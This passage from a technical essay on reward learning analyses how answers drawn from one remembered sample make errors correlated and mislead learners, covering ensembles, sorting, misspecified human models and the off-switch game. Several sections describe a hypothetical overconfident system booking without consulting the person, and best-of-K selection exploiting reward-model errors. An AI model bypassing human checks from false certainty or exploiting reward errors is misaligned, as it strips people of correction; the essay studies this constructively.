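When c is below 0.36, the fresh answers eventually outweigh the stored sample, and the learner picks the right hypothesis. But a learner that estimates the size of the reward gap still gets it wrong. At c = 0.3, its estimate approaches 0.20 if the stored sample favours the mountains and 1.73 if it favours the sea, while the right value is 1.29. Within a single block, any reuse distorts the estimate, but the distortion can reverse the answer only once c reaches 0.36.

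The sandwich variance can't repair this, because widening the interval would still leave its centre wrong. A learner could find evidence of the error in the answers, but only if it modelled reuse and had a good estimate of c. Under MOUNTAINS, a stored sample favouring the mountains would produce 89% "mountains" answers at c = 0.5, so a share of 61% is better explained by SEA and an unlucky sample. The independence likelihood depends only on how many more answers one side has than the other, so a lead of 61 to 39 counts as overwhelming evidence for the leading side.

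The change from this case to the previous one is gradual. Suppose a person with c = 1 answers 30 questions. If all 30 fall in one block, the learner settles on the wrong hypothesis 21.6% of the time. Spreading them equally over three blocks reduces this to 12.0%, and over five blocks to 7.1%. The error rate falls because more blocks provide more samples, even though the number of answers stays the same.

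### Different questions that share scenes

Asking different questions does not avoid the problem if the questions bring the same scenes to mind. Learners usually describe each option by a few features and estimate how much the person values each one. Suppose the person cares about two features, closeness to the sea (with weight w₁) and low price (with weight w₂). Let x₁ and x₂ be option A's values on these features minus option B's. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that the person chooses A are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

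Now suppose the person has pictured a packed beach and a sunburnt child, and that these scenes lower the value they put on the sea by δ for the rest of the block. The log odds become

(w₁ − δ)x₁ + w₂x₂

Every question in which one place is closer to the sea contains the same δ, so comparing Cornwall with the Alps, Crete with the Pyrenees, or a Spanish resort with a Norwegian cabin pushes the estimate of w₁ the same way. If w₁ is 1.29 and δ is 2, the estimate approaches −0.71, which wrongly implies that the person dislikes the sea. The estimate of w₂ is still correct, and the fitted model predicts the person's answers as well as any model could, so checking its fit would not reveal the error. The learner will then underrate every seaside holiday, including those in places that never appeared in the questions.

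Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel, but this shift does not. If δ varies from one sample to the next with variance τ², and one answer alone would leave a variance of v in the estimate of w₁, then after n answers from one block the variance is roughly

τ² + v/n

but the independence likelihood includes only v/n. With τ = 1 and v = 5.9 (the value for someone who chooses the sea 78.4% of the time), a learner with 100 answers would report a standard deviation of 0.24. The true figure would be about 1.03, and another thousand questions would barely reduce it.

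Statisticians who study comparisons have long worried about this kind of dependence. Cattelan considers it more realistic to assume that one person's answers are dependent, and describes several models that allow for dependence between comparisons that share an option. Cattelan's main example is a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, in pairs, as places to study abroad. Paris appeared in five of the 15 comparisons, so a student who happened to recall a bad trip there could have judged it more harshly in all five.

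Some of these models allow for this by giving each student a personal adjustment for each university. The adjustment could reflect either an unlucky memory or a lasting dislike of Paris. The difference hardly matters to an administrator who wants the average preference of all students, because either way, five answers from one student are less informative than five answers from different students. But a learner estimating one student's values has to distinguish the two, because the lasting dislike is part of the reward and the unlucky memory is an error.

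### Mistaking consistency for reliability

The discussion so far assumes that people's error rate is known. If the learner also estimates this rate, for example by fitting the inverse temperature β, reused answers can make people seem more reliable than they are. The learner then overestimates the reliability of each answer as well as the number of independent answers. Cattelan notes that in sports, a standard Bradley-Terry model gives an infinite rating to a player who wins every match. Similarly, a model with no noise best fits ten identical answers to one question.

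In the holiday example, the overcounting gets worse if the learner also estimates how accurate the person is. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that the person is ordinary, with 78.4% of answers right, or careful, with 95% right. After ten answers of "mountains" from one stored sample, it assigns an 87% probability to the person being careful. Its odds on MOUNTAINS are then about 3.1 million to 1, compared with 397,000 to 1 when accuracy was fixed at 78.4%, while the correct odds are still 3.6 to 1.

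The learner will also treat the person's later answers as more reliable. Each answer from a careful person multiplies the odds by 19, compared with 3.63 for an ordinary person. If the person later draws another unlucky sample, the learner will give the resulting mistakes even more weight.

With several people, the learner ends up giving too much weight to the wrong ones. Suppose Anna and Ben share a reward and are each right 78.4% of the time. Anna uses the same sample for all ten questions and answers "mountains" every time. Ben pictures new scenes for each question and answers "sea" eight times and "mountains" twice. The table compares three ways of combining their answers.

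| Method | Odds from Anna | Odds from Ben | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct calculation | 3.6 to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 2,290 to 1 for SEA | 630 to 1 for SEA |
| Independence, known error rate | 397,000 to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 2,290 to 1 for SEA | 174 to 1 for MOUNTAINS |
| Independence, fitted error rate | 3.1 million to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 2,860 to 1 for SEA | 1,090 to 1 for MOUNTAINS |

Ben thought much more and provided much better evidence, but his two dissenting answers make him look careless. A developer who gives more weight to consistent raters could make the same mistake without a formal model.

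### Answers that alternate

Assuming independence overcounts the evidence only when errors are positively correlated. People sometimes vary their answers on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did. If one mistake makes the next less likely, ρ is negative and the effective number of answers exceeds the actual number. With ρ = −0.05, ten answers count as about 18, so a learner that assumes independence would be too cautious.

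Treating answers as independent can also undercount the evidence. Suppose that someone always answers "sea" exactly eight times in ten under SEA and exactly twice in ten under MOUNTAINS. Eight answers of "sea" would then settle the question, but the independence likelihood would give odds of only 2,290 to 1. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, note that intervals from an incorrect likelihood can contain the truth either less or more often than they should. In Friel's small grid, multiplying the probability of each single cell given all the others produced a posterior variance about 30% too large, although using overlapping blocks made it much too small.

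Deliberate variation, or hedging, weakens any claim that assuming independence always leads to overconfidence. Hedging is less likely to cancel out reuse in a long questionnaire, because the effective number of answers depends on the average correlation over all pairs, and people probably hedge mostly between nearby questions that they see as related. Ten answers contain 45 pairs, only nine of which are neighbours. If hedging lowered the correlation between neighbours from 0.25 to −0.1 and left the other pairs at 0.25, the average would still be 0.18, and the ten answers would count as 3.8 independent answers instead of 3.1. Someone who hedged across the whole session could cancel the effect of reuse completely, so the direction of the error needs to be measured for each person.

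### Reward models that have no posterior

Correlated errors can also distort reward models for language models, even though most of these are a single best fit with no posterior to be overconfident. When the labels rest on one misleading sample, the best fit is wrong. If the labels come from many raters who each picture their own scenes, the errors from unlucky samples should mostly cancel, and the best fit should be about right. Errors that the raters share would not cancel, for example if they had all just read the same vivid case in their instructions.

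According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure the variance among their scores. In the simplest version, the models differ only in the random seed used in training. They all learn from the same labels, so they can all learn the same systematic mistake.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such a mistake. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all independent of one another. For an ensemble of k members,

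variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(individual) / k

expected disagreement = Var(individual) × (k − 1) / k

The shared part does not appear in the second formula. With a shared variance of 1, an individual variance of 0.2 and five members, the average score has an error variance of 1.04, but the disagreement is only 0.16. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone cannot identify the shared error. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality.

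*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4. This is good evidence that training adds errors specific to each model, which an ensemble can help detect. The variance gives no evidence about errors in the labels, because all ten models learned from the same labels. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

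Some developers also train each ensemble member on a different random selection of the labels. This helps if they select by rater or by block, but selecting individual labels again assumes that the labels are independent. If ten answers of "mountains" came from one stored sample, any random selection of those answers would still contain only "mountains", and every member would agree.

A shared error becomes more costly when a system searches for high scores. If a language model writes K answers and returns the one with the highest average score, it will tend to pick answers that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, if extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most

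√(2v × log K)

where v is the variance of the average score's error and log is the natural logarithm. (This leaves out any error that affects all K answers equally, which would not change the choice.) For 100 answers, the limit is about three standard deviations. Adding members to the ensemble lowers v only until the shared part is all that remains.

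## When a wrong reward estimate resists correction

A learner with a wrong reward estimate can recover if it keeps asking questions and gives the new answers enough weight. Lock-in occurs when the learner is so confident in the wrong estimate that it stops asking or needs far more contrary evidence than it should. A few reused answers can cause this well before the learner has asked enough questions to converge on the wrong reward.

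### Stopping too early

Suppose the learner in the holiday example asks questions until it is 99% sure of either SEA or MOUNTAINS. Each answer multiplies the odds of the option it favours by 3.63, so the learner stops when one option leads by four answers. The odds are then 174 to 1, and the learner reports a 0.6% chance of error. Gu and Xu (2023) prove in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* that this stopping rule keeps the true error rate below the chosen limit if the noise in each answer is independent. Their formula gives an average of about seven questions in this case.

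If the person answers every question from one stored sample, the first four answers always match. The learner stops after four questions and still estimates a 0.6% chance of error, but it is wrong 21.6% of the time. The table gives illustrative results for other values of c when the whole session is one block.

| Reuse probability c | Average number of questions | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
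| 0 | 7.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 18.4% |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 21.6% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 21.6% |

Session length is a poor warning sign of a wrong estimate. At c = 0.5, the learner asks about as many questions as it would with no reuse, but is wrong about thirty times as often.

Demanding more certainty can raise the learner's error rate. If the learner requires 99.9% certainty, it needs a lead of six answers instead of four, and at c = 0.5 its error rate rises from 18.4% to 20.2%. When the stored sample favours the mountains, 61% of the answers are wrong, so the learner reaches the right conclusion only through a lucky run of correct answers, which is less likely to produce a lead of six than a lead of four.

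### The cost of recovering

Suppose the learner has counted ten reused answers of "mountains" as independent, but SEA is true. It keeps asking, and the person now pictures new scenes for every question. On average, each fresh answer moves the balance towards the sea by 0.784 − 0.216 = 0.568 answers. The learner therefore needs about 10/0.568, or 18, fresh answers to return to even odds, and about 25 to become 99% sure of SEA. If it had counted the ten reused answers as one, it would have needed about two and nine, respectively.

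Each reused answer adds to the number of fresh answers needed to correct the estimate, and undoing a hundred reused answers would take about 176 fresh ones. A learner that has already stopped asking never receives those fresh answers, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as complaints about the holidays it books.

### Choosing the next question

Many learners choose the question that they expect to tell them most about the reward. They measure this in bits, where one bit would settle a choice between two equally likely hypotheses. Gu and Xu give the information in one answer with error rate p, starting from even odds, as

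1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.216, a first answer provides about 0.25 bits of information. A second answer from fresh scenes provides about 0.17 bits, because the first has already shifted the learner's beliefs. If the second answer might come from the stored sample, it provides only 0.11 bits at c = 0.5, 0.04 at c = 0.8 and zero at c = 1. A model that assumes independence predicts 0.17 bits for the second answer in every case.

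This can lead the learner to ask the less informative question. Suppose it can either ask again about the sea and the mountains or ask about price, and the price question provides 0.1 bits of information. At c = 0.8, the price question is more than twice as informative, but the learner asks about the sea and the mountains again.

Later in the session, the learner makes the opposite mistake and undervalues fresh answers. After four matching answers from one stored sample, it expects only 0.006 bits from another answer. The correct probability of its favoured hypothesis is still 78.4%, so an answer from fresh scenes would be worth 0.17 bits, almost thirty times as much. A robot like Bıyık and colleagues', which stops when no question seems worth the effort, could therefore stop while a fresh answer would still be useful.

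To find out how much extra someone would pay for a seaside holiday, a learner might ask about £100, then £50, then £75. This search is efficient if the errors are independent, but the photo task suggests that such similar questions make reuse more likely.

Other ways of choosing questions reduce it, even if only by accident. A learner that moves to a new topic whenever the current one looks less informative will spread its questions out. By the time it asks about holidays again, the person may have new scenes in mind. Designers could also do this deliberately by requiring a gap before the learner revisits a topic. Immediate repeats would then serve mainly to estimate c.

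### Getting a fresh sample

Waiting is the simplest way to get a fresh sample, but the experiments with a three-week delay left its benefit uncertain. Seven questions spaced three weeks apart would take 18 weeks, and the person's tastes might change in that time. Covering many topics in each session and returning to each one in a later session is easier and adds no questions.

Cues work faster, but the slot-machine and photo experiments tested only whether cues influence people, not whether they lead to answers that better reflect what people want. Even cues split equally between scenes favouring the mountains and scenes favouring the sea are misleading, because under SEA 70% of the scenes favour the sea.

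An open request, such as "picture three other holidays", lets the person choose the scenes. If the person then follows the majority of all six scenes and tosses a coin to break ties, the error rate falls from 21.6% to 16.3%. This assumes that the new scenes are independent of the old ones, which is doubtful if the old scenes influence which new ones come to mind.

A learner could also ask the same person for a second opinion. The psychologists Herzog and Hertwig developed a method in which people assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more with these instructions than without them.

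In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) tested one of these steps in nine studies with 8,465 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of survey respondents who preferred politics to sports, and then made a second, different guess. Before the second guess, half of them had to say whether their original guess was too high or too low.

In the first five studies, this extra question made averaging less useful. In the laboratory study, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 55% of the time without the question and 49% of the time with it. People who just guessed again usually moved towards the middle of the scale, which helped because most first guesses were too extreme. The extra question made people more likely to move away from the middle. In a later study, the question helped when the true answer was extreme, such as the percentage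 of respondents who had tried bungee jumping (5%). The average then beat the first guess 58% of the time, compared with 53% without the question.

The extra question also brought the two guesses closer together. In the laboratory study, it raised their average correlation from 0.55 to 0.72. This correlation is across questions, so it partly reflects differences between the true answers and is not an error correlation. But closeness alone did not explain the harm. When Gaertig and Simmons instead asked whether the true figure was above or below 50%, the guesses were also closer together, yet averaging helped as much as it did without an extra question.

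These studies concerned estimates and forecasts, which have correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences. The method also needs to change for comparisons, because someone told to assume that "mountains" was wrong can only answer "sea", which gives the learner no information about the reward. The learner could instead ask for new scenes or reasons and allow either answer. Comparing these prompts with a plain repeat of the question would show whether they produce answers that depend less on the first one.

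### Sorting with persistent mistakes

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in sorting. An algorithm has to put n items in order by comparing two at a time, and each comparison gives the wrong result with probability p.

If errors are independent each time a comparison is repeated, the algorithm can recover the correct order almost every time. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple method that repeats each comparison a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the number of items, and takes the majority result. Gu and Xu worked out how many comparisons the best possible method needs for long lists. At the holiday example's error rate of 21.6%, that method needs about five times as many comparisons as it would with no errors.

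If the errors are persistent, a repeated comparison always gives the same result, so repetition is useless. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, show how close an algorithm can get. They measure each item's dislocation, which is the number of places between its position in the output and its correct position. For a fixed error rate below 25%, their algorithm achieves the following with high probability:

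- The largest dislocation of any item is O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than a multiple of log n.
- The total dislocation of all the items is O(n), or at most a fixed number of places per item on average.
- The running time is O(n log n), which matches the growth rate for sorting without errors.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these growth rates. In particular, any algorithm puts two items that belong k places apart in the wrong order with probability at least

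½ × (p / (1 − p))^(2k − 1)

At p = 0.216, this is about 14% for neighbours and 1% for items two places apart. The upper limits are less precise because the constants in the proofs are very large. These limits describe how errors grow with the length of the list, but are of little use for a list of a hundred holidays.

The algorithm does well because other comparisons can make up for a faulty one. To find an item's place, it compares the item with several neighbours of a reference item, never repeating a pair, and most of those comparisons will be right. This requires errors on different pairs to be independent, as Geissmann and colleagues assume, but shared scenes violate that assumption.

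Suppose a list contains 50 seaside and 50 mountain holidays, and the person would, on fuller reflection, prefer every seaside holiday to every mountain one. If unlucky scenes reverse all 2,500 comparisons between the two kinds but leave those within each kind correct, sorting puts all the mountain holidays first, and every holiday is 50 places from where it belongs. The answers are all consistent with one another, so no algorithm could detect the mistake from the comparisons alone.

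### Experiments with wrong models of people

Three studies of reward inference between 2020 and 2022 examined what happens when a learner has a wrong model of the person. They relied mainly on simulated people.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had in mind. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations of people finding their way across a grid, some wrong assumptions tended to make the learner overconfident and others underconfident. In the worst cases, the learner came to believe nearly the opposite of the truth. A shopper who overlooks the cheaper packet every week would keep misleading the robot in the same way, but the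 simulations did not test repeated choices because each simulated person gave only one demonstration.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without considering a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes softmax choice infers that the distant reward is worth little more than the nearby one. In several cases, learners that made this assumption about biased people did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. Learners that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better, so even a rough model of reuse might be useful.

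Chan and colleagues scored each learner by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward and heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the holiday example with full reuse, a learner that never asks has a log loss of 0.69. One that assumes independence does worse, with an average log loss of 0.86 after three answers and 2.8 after ten. Its best guess is still right 78.4% of the time, however, compared with 50% for a learner that never asks. Overcounting does more harm when the learner's decisions depend on how sure it is.

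Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first proved that a tiny difference between the real person and the model can cause a huge error in the reward, but only by constructing a bias around the exact actions in the data. They then proved that under a smoothness condition, where a larger constant k means that the data pin down the reward more sharply,

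expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person faces. Small errors in the model should therefore cause only small errors in the reward. Tests with simulated biases and with a policy fitted to ten people playing a moon-landing game were consistent with this.

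The bound does not cover dependence between choices, which Hong and colleagues do not discuss. The divergence compares probabilities for one choice at a time. In the holiday example, a person who reuses a sample is right 78.4% of the time on any one question, as the learner's model predicts. The divergence is zero, so the bound on the error would also be zero, yet the learner can be almost certain of the wrong hypothesis.

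The reason is that Hong and colleagues simplify the analysis by assuming that the true reward is the one that best fits the data when the person's real choice probabilities are multiplied together. Ten reused answers of "mountains" under SEA violate this assumption, because MOUNTAINS fits them better. Independent answers can violate it too, but only by chance, and the effect of chance averages out over many answers.

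The test with human data would also have missed reuse. It used a single policy that was trained to imitate the pooled games of ten people and chose each action from the current state of the game. If one player kept making a mistake because of something they had in mind, the policy would represent that mistake as a probability of error in that situation.

### Asking before acting

False certainty also affects how a system acts on its estimate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Its objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by proposing the action first, because the person stops only harmful actions. The benefit of proposing first shrinks towards zero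 as the robot becomes more certain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a completely certain robot does better, by its own estimate, to act without asking.

The holiday example gives a simple version of this trade-off. A system considers replacing the person's usual seaside holiday with one in the mountains, which would be 0.4 units better under MOUNTAINS and 0.4 units worse under SEA. Let m be the probability it gives to MOUNTAINS, and h the probability that the person judges the proposal correctly. The expected gains are

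book at once: 0.4 × (2m − 1)

ask first: 0.4 × (m + h − 1)

As long as the mountains look like the better choice, the system should consult the person when the person's reliability, h, is greater than the system's confidence, m.

Suppose the person thinks carefully about real bookings and judges 95% of them correctly. After ten answers of "mountains" from one stored sample, the correct value of m is 78.4%, so the system should ask the person before booking. A system that assumes the answers are independent puts m at 99.9997% and books without asking. It books the wrong holiday in the 21.6% of cases where the sample was misleading. If it had asked, the person would have stopped 95% of those wrong bookings.

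Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add preference learning to the off-switch game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Their robot learns from comparisons and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to the person. They prove that when the person makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. If asking carries a penalty, this holds even when the person never makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did.

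Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should use models that represent uncertainty. This is necessary but may not be enough. Their robot multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which was correct in the simulations because each answer had its own fresh noise. If 30 matching answers came from one stored sample in the holiday example, the same method would give odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1. The robot would still have a posterior, but it would behave almost exactly as if it had no uncertainty.

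*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original game to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes. The robot's best choice then depends on only five statistics. The extended game allows for more realistic human behavior than the softmax model does, but the robot's choice still depends on its belief, so overconfidence can still lead it to act without asking.

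A system shouldn't always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car has good reason to be confident about where to go, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. A reward learner that has counted reused answers as independent evidence would be overconfident and would wrongly apply the same reasoning to a competent adult.

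Asking the person helps only if they reconsider the choice. If the system proposes the mountain holiday right after the questionnaire, the person may judge it by the same three scenes and approve the mistake. The 95% figure applies only if the person thinks afresh and carefully, which is more likely if the system waits until the next day or asks them to picture some other holidays first.

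## Likelihoods that allow comparisons to share a sample

Spacing out questions and asking for new scenes both improve the answers a learner receives. Designers can also keep the same questions and change the likelihood, so that ten answers from one sample no longer count as ten pieces of evidence. Simple corrections only make the learner less certain. A likelihood that models how answers share a sample can recover the right reward even when most answers are wrong, but only if it models the sharing accurately.

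### Averaging over the hidden sample

The most direct remedy treats the stored sample as something the learner doesn't know. For each sample the person might have drawn, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the answers. It then averages over the possible samples:

P(q1, …, qn | r) = Σ P(s | r) × P(q1 | s, r) × … × P(qn | s, r)

Here s is the stored sample, and the sum covers every possible sample. The learner can multiply the answers' probabilities inside the sum because the answers are independent given both the reward and the sample. If the answers come from several blocks, the learner computes this sum for each block and multiplies the results.

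The learner has to multiply the answers' probabilities within each sample before averaging over samples. If it averaged for each answer separately and then multiplied, every wrong answer would have a probability of 21.6%, as in the independence likelihood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a similar formula in which a rater's preferences depend on a hidden state, such as stress. Their formula averages over states separately for each comparison, so it shows how a shift in raters' states can bias labels but does not link the labels that share a state.

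In the holiday example, the sum has two terms because only the verdict of the stored sample matters. The table shows how often the person answers "mountains" in the long run at c = 0.5. The numbers are again illustrative.

| True reward | Stored sample favours the sea | Stored sample favours the mountains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEA | 10.8% | 60.8% |
| MOUNTAINS | 39.2% | 89.2% |

Ten answers of "mountains" then give odds of about 168 to 1 for MOUNTAINS, compared with 397,000 to 1 under independence. When the answers are mixed, the two likelihoods can favor different rewards. For example, if SEA is true but the stored sample is misleading, 12 of the first 20 answers might be "mountains". The independence likelihood then gives odds of 174 to 1 for MOUNTAINS. Averaging over samples gives about 5 to 1 for SEA, because the expected share of "mountains" answers is closest to 60% under SEA with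 a misleading sample. If 61 of the first 100 answers are "mountains", averaging raises the odds for SEA to about 15,600 to 1, so the learner finds the right reward without a fresh sample.

This works only if the learner has the right value of c, and a wrong value can do more harm than ignoring reuse altogether. Suppose the person's reuse probability is 0.2, but the learner assumes 0.5. Under SEA, a person with a misleading sample will answer "mountains" about 37% of the time. That is close to the 39% that the learner expects under MOUNTAINS, so after 100 answers the learner gives odds of about 90,000 to 1 for MOUNTAINS, the wrong hypothesis. A learner that assumed independence would have favored SEA, because most of the answers were "sea".

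A learner that doesn't know c can also average over its possible values. A share of 61% could come from SEA with c = 0.5 or from MOUNTAINS with c = 0.22, with a misleading sample in both cases. If every value of c was equally likely beforehand, these explain the share equally well, and in a long block any share between 21.6% and 78.4% leaves the learner at even odds. A higher share gives odds of about 13 to 1 for MOUNTAINS, and further questions in the same block don't raise them. The learner is no longer overconfident, but it needs other evidence about c, such as repeated questions within and between blocks.

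At c = 1, knowing c doesn't help, because only new blocks add evidence. Four blocks that agree give odds of 174 to 1.

The learner also has to be given the start of each block and the set of possible samples. The holiday example has only two verdicts, but a person who draws three different scenes from a stock of 100 could draw any of 161,700 samples. Working through them all for every candidate reward would be slow, and nobody could list a real person's scenes anyway.

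### Random effects in comparison models

Statisticians avoid listing the samples by describing their effect, which is to shift how much the person values each option. The idea goes back to a model of comparisons that Thurstone published in 1927. It treats the value a person puts on an option as a draw from a bell curve. In a later version that Cattelan reviews, a person prefers option i to option j when

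T_i − T_j + e_ij > 0

T_i is the person's own value for option i, and e_ij is fresh noise for the pair i and j. The person keeps the same T_i throughout, which links all of their comparisons that include option i. The values of different options can also be correlated. For example, an unpleasant memory of a beach could lower the person's values for both Cornwall and Crete, which would link a question about Cornwall to one about Crete even if the two questions have no option in common.

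The learner computes the likelihood by averaging over all the values T might take, just as it averaged over samples before. The Bradley-Terry model allows the same extension through personal adjustments for each option, which statisticians call random effects. Some extensions are too narrow to help with sample reuse. According to Cattelan, a 1983 model by Lancaster and Quade allows correlation only between one judge's answers about the same pair of options, so it would miss errors shared across different pairs.

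The survey of 303 Viennese students shows the effect of the shared values. Cattelan fitted one Thurstone model that assumed independence and another that gave each student their own values for the six universities. The two models use different scales, so the table shows the second set of estimates converted to the scale of the first with a formula Cattelan provides. Each estimate is a university's advantage over Stockholm, the least popular choice. The last two columns divide the original estimates by their standard errors, so a higher number means a more precise estimate.

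| University | Estimate, assuming independence | Estimate, allowing dependence | Estimate ÷ error, assuming independence | Estimate ÷ error, allowing dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | 1.00 | 1.08 | 23.2 | 15.5 |
| Paris | 0.57 | 0.54 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Barcelona | 0.33 | 0.33 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| St. Gallen | 0.32 | 0.29 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Milan | 0.24 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

The ranking stays the same and no estimate moves by more than about 10%, but the ratios in the last column are 29–43% lower. Precision grows with the square root of the number of answers, so each student's 15 comparisons carried roughly as much information as five to seven and a half independent ones. This figure is rough because Cattelan fitted the two models by different methods and the second also involved estimating the correlations. Still, this is a real example of estimates that are about right but look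 too precise.

Sample reuse may explain little of this dependence. In another model of the same data, Cattelan found that students with good Italian were more likely to choose Milan and those with good French were more likely to choose Paris. Speaking Italian is a lasting reason to prefer Milan, so a learner that wanted to know one student's reward would need to split the student's adjustment in two:

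value in this block = lasting value + temporary shift

To separate the two, the learner needs answers from the same person in several blocks, which a one-off survey doesn't provide.

Computing the likelihood can also be slow. For the university data, it requires averaging over five dimensions for each of the 303 students, or over 15 with another version of the formula. Cattelan instead used a composite likelihood built from pairs of answers and worked out the uncertainty student by student. In simulations with 100 judges and four options, this method's 95% intervals contained the true values 93% to 98.5% of the time for a simple model and 91% to 96% of the time for a more complicated one.

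Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so several patterns of correlation can fit the same answers equally well, however much computing power is available. Cattelan gives two solutions that fit the university data identically, one with a correlation of −0.50 between Paris and St. Gallen and the other with −0.69. A learner must therefore add assumptions to the comparison data to estimate how strongly two options share an error.

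Researchers use such models for labels from experts. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of decisions in mental healthcare, fits a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each clinician who annotated it. The model uses each clinician's answers to all the questions to smooth the labels while preserving differences between clinicians. Because a clinician's parameters apply to all of their answers, they can describe a lasting outlook but not a set of scenes the clinician had in mind for only one afternoon.

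### Drawing a policy once

Robots and game-playing systems usually need to predict a sequence of actions, for which researchers often use a version of the softmax model with fresh noise at each step. Laidlaw and Dragan move the randomness to the start. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person draws a whole policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in every situation, and then follows it. The probability of drawing policy π is

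P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone who draws a slightly bad policy will repeat its mistakes. To predict the next action, the model works out which policies fit the person's earlier actions and averages their predictions.

For the commuter who takes a longer route four days in a row, the Boltzmann policy distribution predicts another trip by that route, unlike the softmax model. How quickly it learns such habits depends on a setting, α, that controls how consistent people are assumed to be. With three routes and the reward left aside, four trips by one route raise its predicted probability from 33% to

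(4 + α) / (4 + 3α)

This is 91% at α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan used in most of their experiments, and 71% at α = 1. The known advantage of the shortest route would lower both figures somewhat.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann policy distribution on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts and lasted about three minutes each, or 1,200 steps. At each step, the models predicted a player's next action from the game so far. The softmax model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it used no human games other than the one it was predicting. In the paper's examples, players returned to the same situation several times and made the same poor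 move each time. The Boltzmann policy distribution began to predict this move, while the softmax model kept predicting a better one.

Some of the softmax model's failure came from the data, in which most actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. A model could score well by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the softmax model did better but still did worse than the other two. They also tried a model that adapted to each player without information about the reward. It seemed to do well until they removed the "stay" actions, which suggests that information about the reward mattered as well as each player's habits.

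They then trained artificial cooking partners to work with the kind of person each model describes, and tested them with a simulated human in 1,000 games from each starting arrangement. Partners trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the softmax model. But giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier moves made little difference, so the advantage may not have come from adapting to individual players.

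All these experiments tested predictions of behaviour when the goal was already known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward inference, but leave that to future work. Reward inference is harder because a commuter who keeps taking the longer route may simply enjoy it. A model in which people draw one policy and never replace it corresponds to c = 1 in the holiday example, where ten identical answers count as one. That is right for someone who never reconsiders, but it discards most of the evidence from someone who pictures new scenes each time. A model that lets the person draw a new policy for each block would match sample reuse better.

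These likelihoods would also take more computing. For one known reward in each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies from 1,000 random numbers, then trained another on games played by 50,000 of those policies. A reward learner would have to do something similar for every reward it considered, or train one network that covers them all.

### Weakening the likelihood

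A learner can avoid modelling the sample altogether by giving all the answers less weight. It raises the likelihood to a power ω between zero and one before combining it with the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ω

At ω = 0.5, for example, ten answers have the influence of five. A natural choice for n answers from one block is

ω = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

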